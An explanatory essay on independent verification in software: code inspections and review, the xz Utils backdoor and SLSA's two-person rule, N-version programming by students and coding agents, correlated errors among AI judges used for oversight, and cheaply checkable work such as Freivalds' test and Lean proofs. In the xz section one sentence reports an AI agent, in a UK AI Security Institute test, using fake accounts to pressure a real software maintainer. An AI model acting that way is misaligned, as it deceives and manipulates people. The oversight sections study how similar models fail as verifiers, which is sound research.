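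A code reviewer has little independence by the engineering standard's definitions. Reviewer and author often work in the same team, the author often picks the reviewer, and the reviewer will soon need approval for their own changes. Factories in Gujarat also picked their auditors, but a code reviewer has more reason to be strict than those auditors had, because the reviewer's team has to work with the code they approve.

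### Inspections at IBM

Code review grew out of a much heavier procedure, which Michael Fagan described in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). At IBM, teams of about four people went through a program together before anyone tested it. Each team included the program's designer, the coder who had implemented the design, the tester, and a moderator who ran the inspection. Fagan preferred a moderator from an unrelated project, who would be more objective. If one person had both designed and coded the program, a programmer from a similar project took the coder's role.

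Each inspector first studied the material alone, with a list of the errors that recent inspections had found most often. The team then met for no more than two hours at a time, because tired teams found fewer errors. One member, usually the coder, explained the program in his own words and covered every branch at least once, while the others looked for mistakes. The moderator noted each error, and the team moved on without discussing how to fix it. Afterwards the moderator made sure the coder had dealt with every error. If the corrections changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

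For operating-system code, Fagan suggested an hour of preparation for every 125 lines and an hour of meeting for every 150. At those rates, four people need about 59 hours between them to inspect 1,000 lines. Inspections of business programs went four to six times faster.

Fagan's highest detection figure comes from one of those business programs, 4,439 lines long, at the insurer Aetna. Inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per 1,000 lines, and the first round of testing found another eight. Later tests and six months of use revealed none, so the inspections had caught 82% of the known errors. In a systems-programming project, inspections caught about two-thirds of the errors found during development.

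These figures probably overstate what reading code can achieve. They leave out errors that nobody found, so the true miss rates were at least 18% and about a third. They also combine design and code inspections, and either one alone caught fewer errors. Fagan warned that IBM's results might not hold elsewhere.

Later researchers questioned whether inspectors needed to meet. Fagan thought that inspectors found most errors in the meeting, but Lawrence Votta found that they had already noticed most of them while preparing alone. Another experiment found no significant difference in detection between inspections with and without a meeting. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how such results helped lead to reviews without meetings. The meeting also primed the inspectors, because they heard the coder's account of the program as they read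 it.

Speed mattered too. An inspection took about 10 days, while the projects that Peter Rigby and Christian Bird studied in 2013 typically reviewed a change in one, according to Cipriani (2021), in *Code Review is Work*. Google's reviews were faster still:

| | Fagan's inspection | Review at Google, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| People besides the author | About three | Usually one |
| Setting | Meetings of up to two hours | Online, each person in their own time |
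| Amount of code | About 150 lines per hour of meeting | Median change of 24 lines |
| Time to finish | About 10 days | Median under 4 hours |
| Purpose | Finding errors | Readable code, shared knowledge and finding errors |

### What everyday reviews find

Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), asked 873 programmers and 165 managers at Microsoft why they reviewed code. Finding defects was the top reason for 44% of each group. The researchers then sorted 570 comments from real reviews. Only 78 (14%) concerned defects, while 165 (29%) suggested improvements such as clearer wording or the removal of unused code. Most of the defect comments pointed out small logic errors. Six dealt with high-level problems and five with security.

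The 14% is a share of comments. It can't be used to work out what share of defects reviewers missed, because nobody knew how many the code contained. The sample also included only discussions with at least two comments, so it left out any bug that an author fixed without replying. But the programmers' accounts suggest that reviewers miss serious faults. Several complained that colleagues commented on formatting because it was easy, and one senior developer had seen them overlook security problems while doing so.

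Sadowski and colleagues examined about 9 million code changes at Google. More than 80% needed at most one round of corrections, and fewer than a quarter had more than one reviewer. Programmers spent about three hours a week reviewing, on average. In a survey of 44 programmers who had recently had a change reviewed, all agreed that code review at Google was valuable, but only two said the comments had found a bug.

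These answers are compatible, because Google had introduced review mainly to make programmers write code that others could understand. Review also teaches programmers. Those in their first year at Google typically received more than twice as many comments per change as colleagues who had been there longer, and programmers generally had seen far more files than they had edited. Managers at Microsoft also wanted to make sure that nobody could change the code secretly, which helps against deceit even when the reviewer isn't very good at finding bugs.

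Reviewers at Google approved most changes without comment. Many of the changes were tiny, and more than one in ten altered a single line, so reviewers may have had little to say. But an approval, like a nurse's signature, doesn't show how careful the check was. The programmer Kent Beck admits to having approved changes he had no time to understand. In *Party of One for Code Review!*, he says this was already a problem before AI tools began producing code faster than people could review it.

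### What a reviewer must understand

Suppose a library fines readers whose books are more than 14 days late, and a change to its software imposes the fine if `d >= 14`. Any programmer can see that `d` is a poor name, but a reviewer needs to know the library's rule to notice that the test may fine people a day early. To tell whether it does, the reviewer also needs to know what `d` counts. If another file sets `d` to zero on the first late day and counts up from there, `d` reaches 14 on the fifteenth late day and the test is correct.

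Omissions are even harder to spot. If the change should also have exempted children's books, the program will be wrong even if every line in the diff is right. About half of the errors found in the Aetna inspections were logic errors, and most of those were omissions.

To find defects, a reviewer has to know what the change is for and what the surrounding code assumes. Microsoft's programmers told Bacchelli and Bird that gaining this understanding was the hardest part of reviewing, and that finding defects required more of it than any other purpose of review. In the survey, 91% said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mainly deeper and more detailed. These are opinions rather than counts of defects found, but earlier research cited by Sadowski and colleagues also found that reviewers who knew the code made more useful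 comments.

Knowing the code also makes a reviewer less dependent on the author. Reviewers new to a file tend to start with the author's description of the change, which primes them to see the change as the author does. Reviewers responsible for the file often go straight to the code. But a reviewer who works closely with the author may share the author's mistaken assumptions.

Large changes are harder to review. At Fagan's meeting rate of 150 lines an hour, a 24-line change takes about 10 minutes and a 1,250-line change takes more than eight hours. Google's reviewers made an average of 12.5 comments on changes of about 1,250 lines, or one for every 100 lines. Sadowski and colleagues cite other studies which found that the number of useful comments falls as changes grow. Google therefore urges its programmers to split their work into small changes. Each piece is then easier to understand,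 but a reviewer can miss what the pieces do together.

### How the backdoor got into xz

xz Utils is a set of programs for compressing data, and many Linux systems include it. For years Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby, deciding which changes to accept and publishing new versions. By 2022 the work had become a burden to him, amid long-term mental-health problems.

A contributor who used the name Jia Tan had recently started to send him helpful changes. Other accounts, with names such as Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, pressed Collin to accept help with the project. They appeared to be frustrated users. Soon after Tan gained a bigger role they went quiet, which the security company ReversingLabs takes as a sign of a coordinated campaign with fake accounts. (In July 2026, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent also used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a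 real software project.)

According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Tan then did useful work for more than two years, and Collin made Tan a co-maintainer. By 2023 Tan was adding changes to xz without needing anyone else's approval. In March 2023 Tan became the main contact for xz at a Google service that automatically tests open-source programs.

A new version of xz released in late February 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get into other people's computers. A second version with the backdoor followed on 9 March. Most of the malicious code was disguised as test data in the project's public files. Another part existed only in the packaged release that Linux distributors download.

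Andres Freund, a developer from outside the xz project, noticed that remote logins on a development version of Debian Linux were slow and used too much processor time. He traced the problem to xz. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but the backdoor was in xz's own releases. He disclosed it on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), and distributors withdrew the affected versions.

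The backdoor had reached only a few systems that ran very new software, according to Red Hat, one of the affected distributors. The Intercept (2024) judged that Freund had prevented a large-scale security catastrophe.

### Which separation was missing

Tan could write a change, approve it and publish the release that contained it. Sally, the court cashier, had a similar combination of powers. Collin was still involved with xz, but Tan didn't need his agreement.

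Public access to xz's code was a weak substitute for a reviewer. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) points out that the public files revealed nothing amiss because the backdoor was disguised and the release contained something they lacked. People who read those files were therefore checking something different from what users installed. The apparent users who had pressed Collin were no better as a source of evidence. If they worked with Tan, Collin was hearing one party's wishes from several accounts, much as EY kept receiving evidence about Wirecard from the same small group.

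Freund's evidence came from his own computer, which Tan did not control. He could start investigating without knowing much about compression because he knew roughly how much work a login should take. But nobody had assigned him to check xz, and he might never have looked if the backdoor had run faster.

### The two-person rule

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry standard for protecting software from tampering before it reaches users. The current version, 1.2, announced in November 2025, has four levels for source code (SLSA, 2025). Level 1 requires a project to keep its code in a system that stores every version. Level 2 adds a reliable record of who changed what, and Level 3 adds automatic enforcement of the project's own rules. Level 4 requires two people to agree to each change.

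SLSA's *Source* requirements use "trusted persons" to mean humans whom the project has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an AI reviewer doesn't count. A change by a trusted person needs approval from one other trusted person, and a change by an outsider needs approval from two. Reviewers must approve the final version, so an author can't get approval for a harmless change and then alter it. A project may exempt some automated tools, but an attacker who takes over one of them can bypass review.

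Under this rule, Tan would have needed approval from Collin or another trusted person to add the disguised files to xz. Collin might well have approved them, because a person can't read compressed data by eye and the files would have come from a colleague with a long record of good work. The standard says that a review tool should help people to interpret such files, but this can't guarantee that they will recognise a disguise.

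SLSA also lists threats that it does not currently address. Two trusted people may collude, an author may make harmful code look harmless, and a reviewer may approve a change without reading it. According to an older SLSA page, two-person review caught most but not all of the disguised security flaws that researchers tried to plant in Linux.

Fake identities are another weakness. The standard tells projects to ensure that nobody controls two accounts that can approve changes, but it lets contributors use pseudonyms, as many open-source programmers do. Whoever was behind Tan could have spent another two years getting a second fake identity accepted as a maintainer.

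The two-person rule for source code also doesn't cover how a maintainer packages a release, for which SLSA has separate requirements. At the higher levels, a hosted service assembles the release and signs a record of which source code it used. A distributor can then reject a release that didn't come from the public code. This check takes little skill, like Michael's comparison of receipts with the bank's record, and it would have been a more dependable defence against the xz backdoor than asking Collin to examine the test files.

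A 2024 SLSA draft classed the xz attack as a case of a producer deliberately harming its users, which the standard cannot directly prevent. That seems too pessimistic, because Collin was honest and a two-person rule would have given him the chance to refuse Tan's changes. But if he had left the project to Tan altogether, a rule that relied on the project's own maintainers would have failed, because no honest maintainer would have been left to review the changes.

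### Projects with only one maintainer

A project with one maintainer cannot reach Level 4, because it doesn't have two trusted people. Reviewing twenty changes a month of Google's median size, 480 lines in total, would take a little over three hours at Fagan's meeting rate. But a newcomer would first have to learn the code, and few people volunteer for that. An earlier SLSA draft described the burden of code review as "already too high for most projects", so it did not require a fresh review when an author altered a change after approval, but version 1.2 does.

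For xz, the rule would also have meant more work for Collin, who already had too much. Finding a second person is risky too, since Tan gained access to the project by offering to help.

The maintainers of two small projects could review each other's changes, just as small towns can oversee each other's books. Under SLSA, a trusted person doesn't have to write any of the project's code, so an outside maintainer qualifies if the project authorises them. An established record in another project is also harder to fake than a new account. Meanwhile, a newcomer can propose changes and comment on other people's for years without gaining the right to approve anything.

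A maintainer who can't find a second person can still meet SLSA's lower levels. SLSA recommends Level 2 for organisations of any size, and a hosted service can build the releases. These measures record what the maintainer did but don't require anyone else to approve it beforehand.

Linux distributors can take over some of the checking, since they have more staff than a hobby project. openSUSE's *XZ backdoor brainstorming* page suggests building programs directly from the public code instead of using the packages that maintainers prepare. This would have left the xz backdoor inactive, because the part that switched it on was missing from the public code. An attacker who expected distributors to do this would have to put that part in the public code too, where other people could read it.

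## The launch-interceptor programs: separate builders who made the same mistakes

A code reviewer reads the author's program, and so tends to see the problem partly as the author did. A stricter check is to have another programmer write a second program from the same specification, without seeing the first, and then compare the two programs' outputs. Engineers call this N-version programming, where N is the number of programs. A disagreement shows that at least one program is wrong, and if there are three or more, the system can follow the majority.

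Each program then verifies the others, and the check is independent because no programmer has seen another's solution. Comparing the outputs takes no skill. In the 1980s the Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red when the outputs of two programs didn't match.

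The method doesn't work if the programs make the same mistake. Its supporters assumed this would hardly ever happen. If each of two programs fails once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million uses. On that assumption even mediocre programs would be good enough, and someone suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists.

### A million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities, at least 2,500 miles apart, the same specification for part of an imaginary missile-defence system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size), and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

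The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. They emailed their questions, and if a question exposed a flaw in the specification, everyone got the answer. An earlier experiment had already removed many ambiguities from the specification. Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a single set would not remove the same mistake from every program.

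Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results was wrong. Each input represented an unusual radar event, so if one happened every ten minutes, the million inputs would cover about 20 years.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on more than 99% of the tests. The programs averaged about 700 failures per million tests.

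Two or more of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such coincidences, roughly a tenth of the actual number. (The test statistic in the paper implies 126.) Multiplying the 27 success rates together gives the probability that no program fails on a given test. Subtracting that and the probability that exactly one fails from 1 gives the probability that two or more fail, which is then multiplied by a million to get the expected number of coincidences.

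Some pairs of programs overlapped far more than that. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests and one from California on 936. By chance, they would have shared about 0.3 failures, but the Californian program failed on all 323 tests that the Virginian one did. Shared teaching doesn't explain the overlap, because every shared fault in the initial analysis involved programs from both universities.

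### Different people, same wrong idea

The 27 programs contained 45 faults, and about half of these involved more than one program. Some of the faults found in only one program were slips. One programmer typed `y[i]` where the formula needed `y[j]`, which made the program fail 1,297 times. The shared faults were generally more obscure.

Four programmers needed to compare two angles and compared their cosines instead. In exact mathematics this works, because between 0° and 180° a bigger angle always has a smaller cosine. But computers round numbers, and the specification required a comparison that ignored very small differences. Near 0° and 180°, the cosine hardly changes as the angle changes. For example, an angle of 0.02° is twice as big as one of 0.01°, but both have a cosine of 1.00000 to six significant figures, so a program that compares the cosines to six figures will treat the angles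 as equal.

This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs. But it made two or more of them fail on the same test only eight times, because each program went wrong in its own set of borderline cases. So programmers can share a wrong idea without their programs often failing together.

Another shared mistake involved checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0° if that point is at the end of the line and 180° if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180° case. This caused one of their programs to fail 231 tests and another to fail 37, all of which were among the 231.

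Knight and Leveson attribute both mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry. The specification caused neither. Keeping the programmers apart did not fill those gaps. One reviewer who knew how computers round numbers could have caught the cosine fault, while another programmer without that knowledge would have repeated it.

Testing may also have left a higher proportion of shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and ordinary tests catch the random slips but leave the misunderstandings that many people share. If so, as each program improves, a larger share of its remaining faults will come from those misunderstandings.

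### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment in papers and talks. Nearly five years after the first results appeared, Knight and Leveson answered their objections one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

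The critics mainly complained that a casual classroom exercise is weak evidence about professional work. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the million tests began. In their reply, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also cited a study by Leveson and Timothy Shimeall in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together.

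The critics also had a conflicting result from UCLA, where a team had six flight-control programs written and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson reply that identical faults are the wrong thing to count. In their own programs, faults that looked unrelated, in different parts of the code, had caused failures on the same inputs. The UCLA team had not reported how often its programs failed together. Its specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, so the programs had little room to differ.

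A third objection, which matters more for verification, is that the experiment counted two programs as failing together even if their wrong answers differed, though comparing the answers would expose the disagreement. Knight and Leveson reply that a system that produces no result has also failed. That is true of an aircraft's controls, but less so of a railway signal that can safely turn red. More convincingly, they repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results, as one critic had suggested, and the outcome was the same.

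The strongest support came from a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. It used a development method close to UCLA's, one of the critics took part, and it too found that failures were not independent. But the critics were partly right about process. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work by Cai and colleagues showed that better training, stable specifications and cleaner procedures can greatly reduce the number of coincident failures.

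Voting reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A majority of three programs failed on average about 40 times in a million tests, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed about once. Knight and Leveson warned anyone who relied on voting for extreme reliability, such as the one failure in a billion flight hours that regulators expect of an airliner's critical systems.

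### Why failures coincide when builders never meet

Eckhardt and Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985. They defined an input's difficulty as the share of programs that would fail on it if a great many programmers of the same kind attempted the task. They treated two programmers who never meet as random draws from that group. The two programmers' failures are independent on any one input but correlated across all inputs, because both are more likely to fail on the harder ones.

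Suppose programs receive only two inputs, A and B, equally often. No program fails on A, but 20% fail on B. A randomly chosen program therefore has a 10% chance of failing. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together 0.1 × 0.1, or 1% of the time. But they never fail together on A and fail together on B 0.2 × 0.2, or 4% of the time, so the overall rate is 2%, twice what it would be under independence. The rate is higher because if the first program fails, the input must be B, where the second program's chance of failing is 20% rather than 10%.

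In general, if θ is the difficulty of an input, the probability that both programs fail is the average of θ², which equals

(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what we would expect if the programs failed independently. The variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Rare but very hard inputs increase joint failures the most, relative to what independence would give. If B occurs once in 1,000 inputs and half of all programs fail on it, two programs fail together 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

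In this model, voting reduces errors only on inputs that most programs get right. If 20% of programs get an input wrong, a majority vote of three programs is wrong about 10% of the time. If 60% get it wrong, the vote is wrong about 65% of the time, and adding more voters makes an error almost certain.

Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to builders of different kinds. If one kind fails only on B and another only on A, a mixed pair never fails together, which is better than if their failures were independent. A project that wants a useful second opinion should therefore look for someone who finds different things hard, not just someone who works in another building. It is hard to know in advance who that is, and few projects can collect enough failures to find out.

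### Coding agents write the same program

Coding agents can write many versions of a program more cheaply than 27 hired programmers can. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. They made 69 attempts, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to a million more.

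| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27, by students | 48, by coding agents |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | about 700 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Average failures of a majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

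The agents wrote better programs than the students, but the agents' programs still failed together nearly four times as often as expected by chance. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference to which tests a program failed. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed exactly the same tests.

Most of the overlap came from one piece of geometry. The program must decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, a circle of radius 3 around the origin contains the points (−3, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1), but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 5. If the given radius is 4, a program with this fault reports that the points don't fit.

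Other shared failures occurred because the specification didn't make clear how to measure certain angles. Two interpretations that are equivalent in exact mathematics gave different answers once the program ignored small differences, much as in the cosine fault 40 years earlier.

Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that a majority vote cut average failures from 387 to 131. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy. The drop in the average somewhat overstates the benefit, because the worst program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for 218 of the 387 when averaged over all 48 programs, and almost any two other programs can outvote it.

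The vote could not remove the circle fault. The worst groups of three all failed on 419 tests, and the results are roughly what they would be if 18 of the 48 programs shared a fault that caused those 419 failures. In that case, 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups would contain at least two faulty programs, and the average group would fail 131 tests (5,406 ÷ 17,296 × 419). On this reading, voting eliminated nearly every isolated fault but not the shared one. This also explains why voting helped the students more than the agents, although the students' programs were individually worse, since the students' failures were spread over more kinds of mistake.

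### Other tests of AI-written programs

The launch-interceptor programs were all written for one problem, while *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs of faulty solutions failed together significantly more often than would be expected by chance, and on extreme inputs about 72% did.

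Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the share was 24%. Using different models helped more than using different languages, and rewording the request barely helped. No combination beat the best single model. The strongest pair reached a reliability of 0.97, but the better model in that pair reached 0.98 alone.

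This sounds more pessimistic than the result of Ron and colleagues, but the two studies mostly differ in what they compare voting with. In both, voting beats a typical program but not the best one. It can't beat the best one in the launch-interceptor experiment because 27 programs there never failed. Voting is most useful to someone who has several programs and can't tell which is best.

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. Although 34 programs for one problem failed in 16 different patterns, most had the same underlying flaw. These programs used totals, such as the size of a grid, to judge how values on the grid were connected, without looking at where the values were.

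Almeida and colleagues provide the best evidence that really different builders help. They took thousands of programs that people had submitted to an online programming site in the years before AI tools were common, and paired them with programs from 14 language models. A pair failed only if both members failed. On one of their three problems, with programs that each failed about once in 10,000 tests, the pairs improved on a single program by these factors:

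| Pair | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 168 |
| Two language models | 3,345 |
| One person and one language model | 6,342 |
| Two programs with independent failures | 10,000 |

On this problem, the human programs and the commercial models' programs tended to fail on different inputs. On about three-quarters of the tests, 43% of the human programs failed, but only about 2.5% of the commercial models' programs did. In some comparisons, mixed pairs were more reliable than they would have been if their programs had failed independently, which is possible under Littlewood and Miller's model. The advantage was much smaller elsewhere. On another problem, with programs that failed once in 100,000 tests, a mixed pair improved reliability by a factor of 407, compared with 212 for two human programs and 119 for two model programs. Independent failures would have given a factor of 100,000. Estimates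 for such reliable programs rest on very few failures, so the exact factors deserve little weight.

### When language models judge the same questions

The same problem appears in AI oversight, much of which has models judge whether a statement is true or an answer is good, rather than compare the outputs of programs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 130 language models on multiple-choice questions. The study sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model's mistakes were to those of other developers' models in the same group. The measure allows for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

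Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the Kim team's finding that, on some benchmarks, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, random guessing would produce a match a third of the time. Kim's team also found that errors grow more similar as models improve.

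The contest problems seem to suggest the opposite, since the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. But the studies made different comparisons. Nogueira and colleagues compared strong models mostly with weaker ones, which made simple mistakes that the strong models avoided. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability. Two strong models may both differ from a weak one and still resemble each other, which is worrying if a developer wants one leading model to check another.

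Similarity also biases a model's judgement. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, though the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. A verifier that shares the builder's mistakes misses faults because it also judges the wrong answers to be correct.

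### Accuracy and difference

An obvious remedy is to choose a verifier from another model family, meaning a line of models from one developer, such as Llama or Qwen. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by having 15 openly available models from five families judge claims from five datasets. For this comparison, they used simple classifiers, called probes, rather than the models' written answers. They trained the probes to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true.

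Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing that two models came from different families did little to predict how many errors they shared.

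The reason is that joint error is the sum of the overlap expected by chance and the overlap caused by correlation. In the families with more than one model, each accounted for 4.9 percentage points of the 9.8%. Using models from different families cut the correlation part to 3.8 points, while the chance part, which depends only on the models' error rates, stayed at about 5.

A more accurate verifier reduces both parts. Suppose a builder and a verifier each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36:

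| Verifier's error rate | Correlation with builder | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

Halving the verifier's error rate helps more than twice as much as the lower correlation. A verifier that still errs on 20% of false claims would match that improvement only if the correlation fell to about 0.15.

The same pattern appeared when Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with the models' own yes-or-no outputs. After they adjusted for the outputs' bias toward yes, the share of false claims that both models accepted was 13.3% for outputs and 9.1% for probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, and their errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors.

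Using a verifier that differs from the builder can still help, since human and AI programmers like those above may differ far more than two model families do. Verification is harder when the builder is more capable than any available verifier. The verifier is then less accurate than the builder on the same questions, so it needs an easier task.

### What a panel of judges is worth

If one AI judge is unreliable, a developer can use several and take a majority vote. Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to classify pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The 1,000 pairs came from a collection that 100 people had labelled, and the majority's label counted as correct.

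On average, the errors of any two judges had a correlation of 0.391. To turn this into a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have an average correlation of r, their number of effective votes is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

With nine judges, the formula gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, so the average of their errors is about as noisy as the average of two independent judges' errors. Averaging nine independent errors cancels much of the noise, but averaging correlated errors leaves most of it.

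The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On three other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Choosing one judge from each family hardly helped either, because the most similar pairs came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

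Even unanimous agreement was weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and they were wrong on 29 of these, or 9%. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the items they all agreed on.

Some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable, because Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagreed about. But ambiguity can't be the main explanation. When at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes, and on a set of questions with fixed answers it had 1.99. The paper also estimates that a panel of people would have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, but that comparison favours people, because their own majority defined the right answer and so could never be wrong.

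A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE*, a 2026 paper on labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and instructions as judges. It reports an average correlation of 0.36, which makes the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel did better than every individual judge. Two or three effective votes can help if no single judge stands out, or if nobody has the labelled examples needed to identify the best one.

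In Kohli's panel, five judges already provided 1.96 of the 2.18 effective votes. Adding any number of judges with the same correlation would keep the total below 2.6, while halving the correlation among nine judges would raise it to about 3.5.

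## Machine-checked proofs: a simple verifier for a more capable builder

Every judge on a panel has to answer the same question as the builder, so a panel helps little when the builder is more capable than all of its members. Some work is much easier to check. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number into two primes, a calculation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two 125-digit factors, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. The verifier doesn't need to know how the team found the factors or whether the team is honest.

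### Checking a multiplication without redoing it

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product of two matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers, with less computation than multiplying them again. To get one entry in the product of matrices A and B, the builder takes a row of A and a column of B, multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. If both matrices are 1,000 by 1,000, the product has a million entries, and each needs 1,000 multiplications and 999 additions, for a total of about 2 billion operations.

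Suppose the builder hands over a matrix C and says that it equals AB. The verifier tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a vector r, which is a list of zeros and ones. It then computes Br, A(Br) and Cr. If C is right, A(Br) and Cr are identical. Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes about 2 million operations, so the three multiplications in a round take about 6 million, or 0.3% of the original work.

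One round can miss an error. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the builder's C has 51 instead of 50. If r is (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), which exposes the error. If r is (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so C passes the check.

A wrong matrix of any size fails each round at least half the time. Once all the coins have been tossed except the one for a wrong entry's column, at most one of the two results of that last toss can make the errors in the entry's row cancel out. The chance of a wrong matrix passing 20 rounds is therefore at most (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Twenty rounds take about 120 million operations, a seventeenth of the work of multiplying again. A correct matrix passes every round as long as the arithmetic is exact.

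The guarantee disappears if the builder knows r in advance. In the small example, a builder who knew that r would be (1, 0) could write anything in the second column. A builder who knew all 20 vectors for the larger matrices could also cheat, because the vectors put only 20 conditions on the 1,000 entries in each row, and wrong numbers can easily satisfy those. The verifier must therefore toss the coins after receiving C, just as the colleges in Gujarat did not announce which readings they would repeat.

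Faster methods of multiplying matrices exist, but they can't close the gap between multiplying and checking. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, describes a method that OpenAI's AI found in October 2026. The number of steps it needs grows roughly as n^2.25 for n by n matrices. In November OpenAI proved that any method made of ordinary arithmetic steps needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. The number of steps in Freivalds' test grows only as n², so for large enough matrices, checking a product provably takes less computation than finding it. Such proofs are rare. For example, nobody has proved that factoring has to be slow, even though no fast method is known for ordinary computers.

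### How Lean checks a proof

A person reading a mathematical proof can miss a gap in it. A formal proof avoids gaps by spelling out every step down to the basic rules of logic. Such proofs have so many steps that people generally use computers to check them, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

Lean is a widely used program for writing and checking formal proofs. Its kernel, a small trusted program, checks every finished proof. Suppose Lean's library contains one proof that, for every whole number n, if n is even then n + 2 is even, and another that 4 is even. To show that 6 is even, the builder applies the first proof to 4 and supplies the second. The kernel puts 4 in place of n, checks that the second proof establishes "4 is even", and accepts that 4 + 2 is even. It then calculates that 4 + 2 is 6. If the builder had instead supplied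 a proof that 4 is positive, the kernel would have rejected the step.

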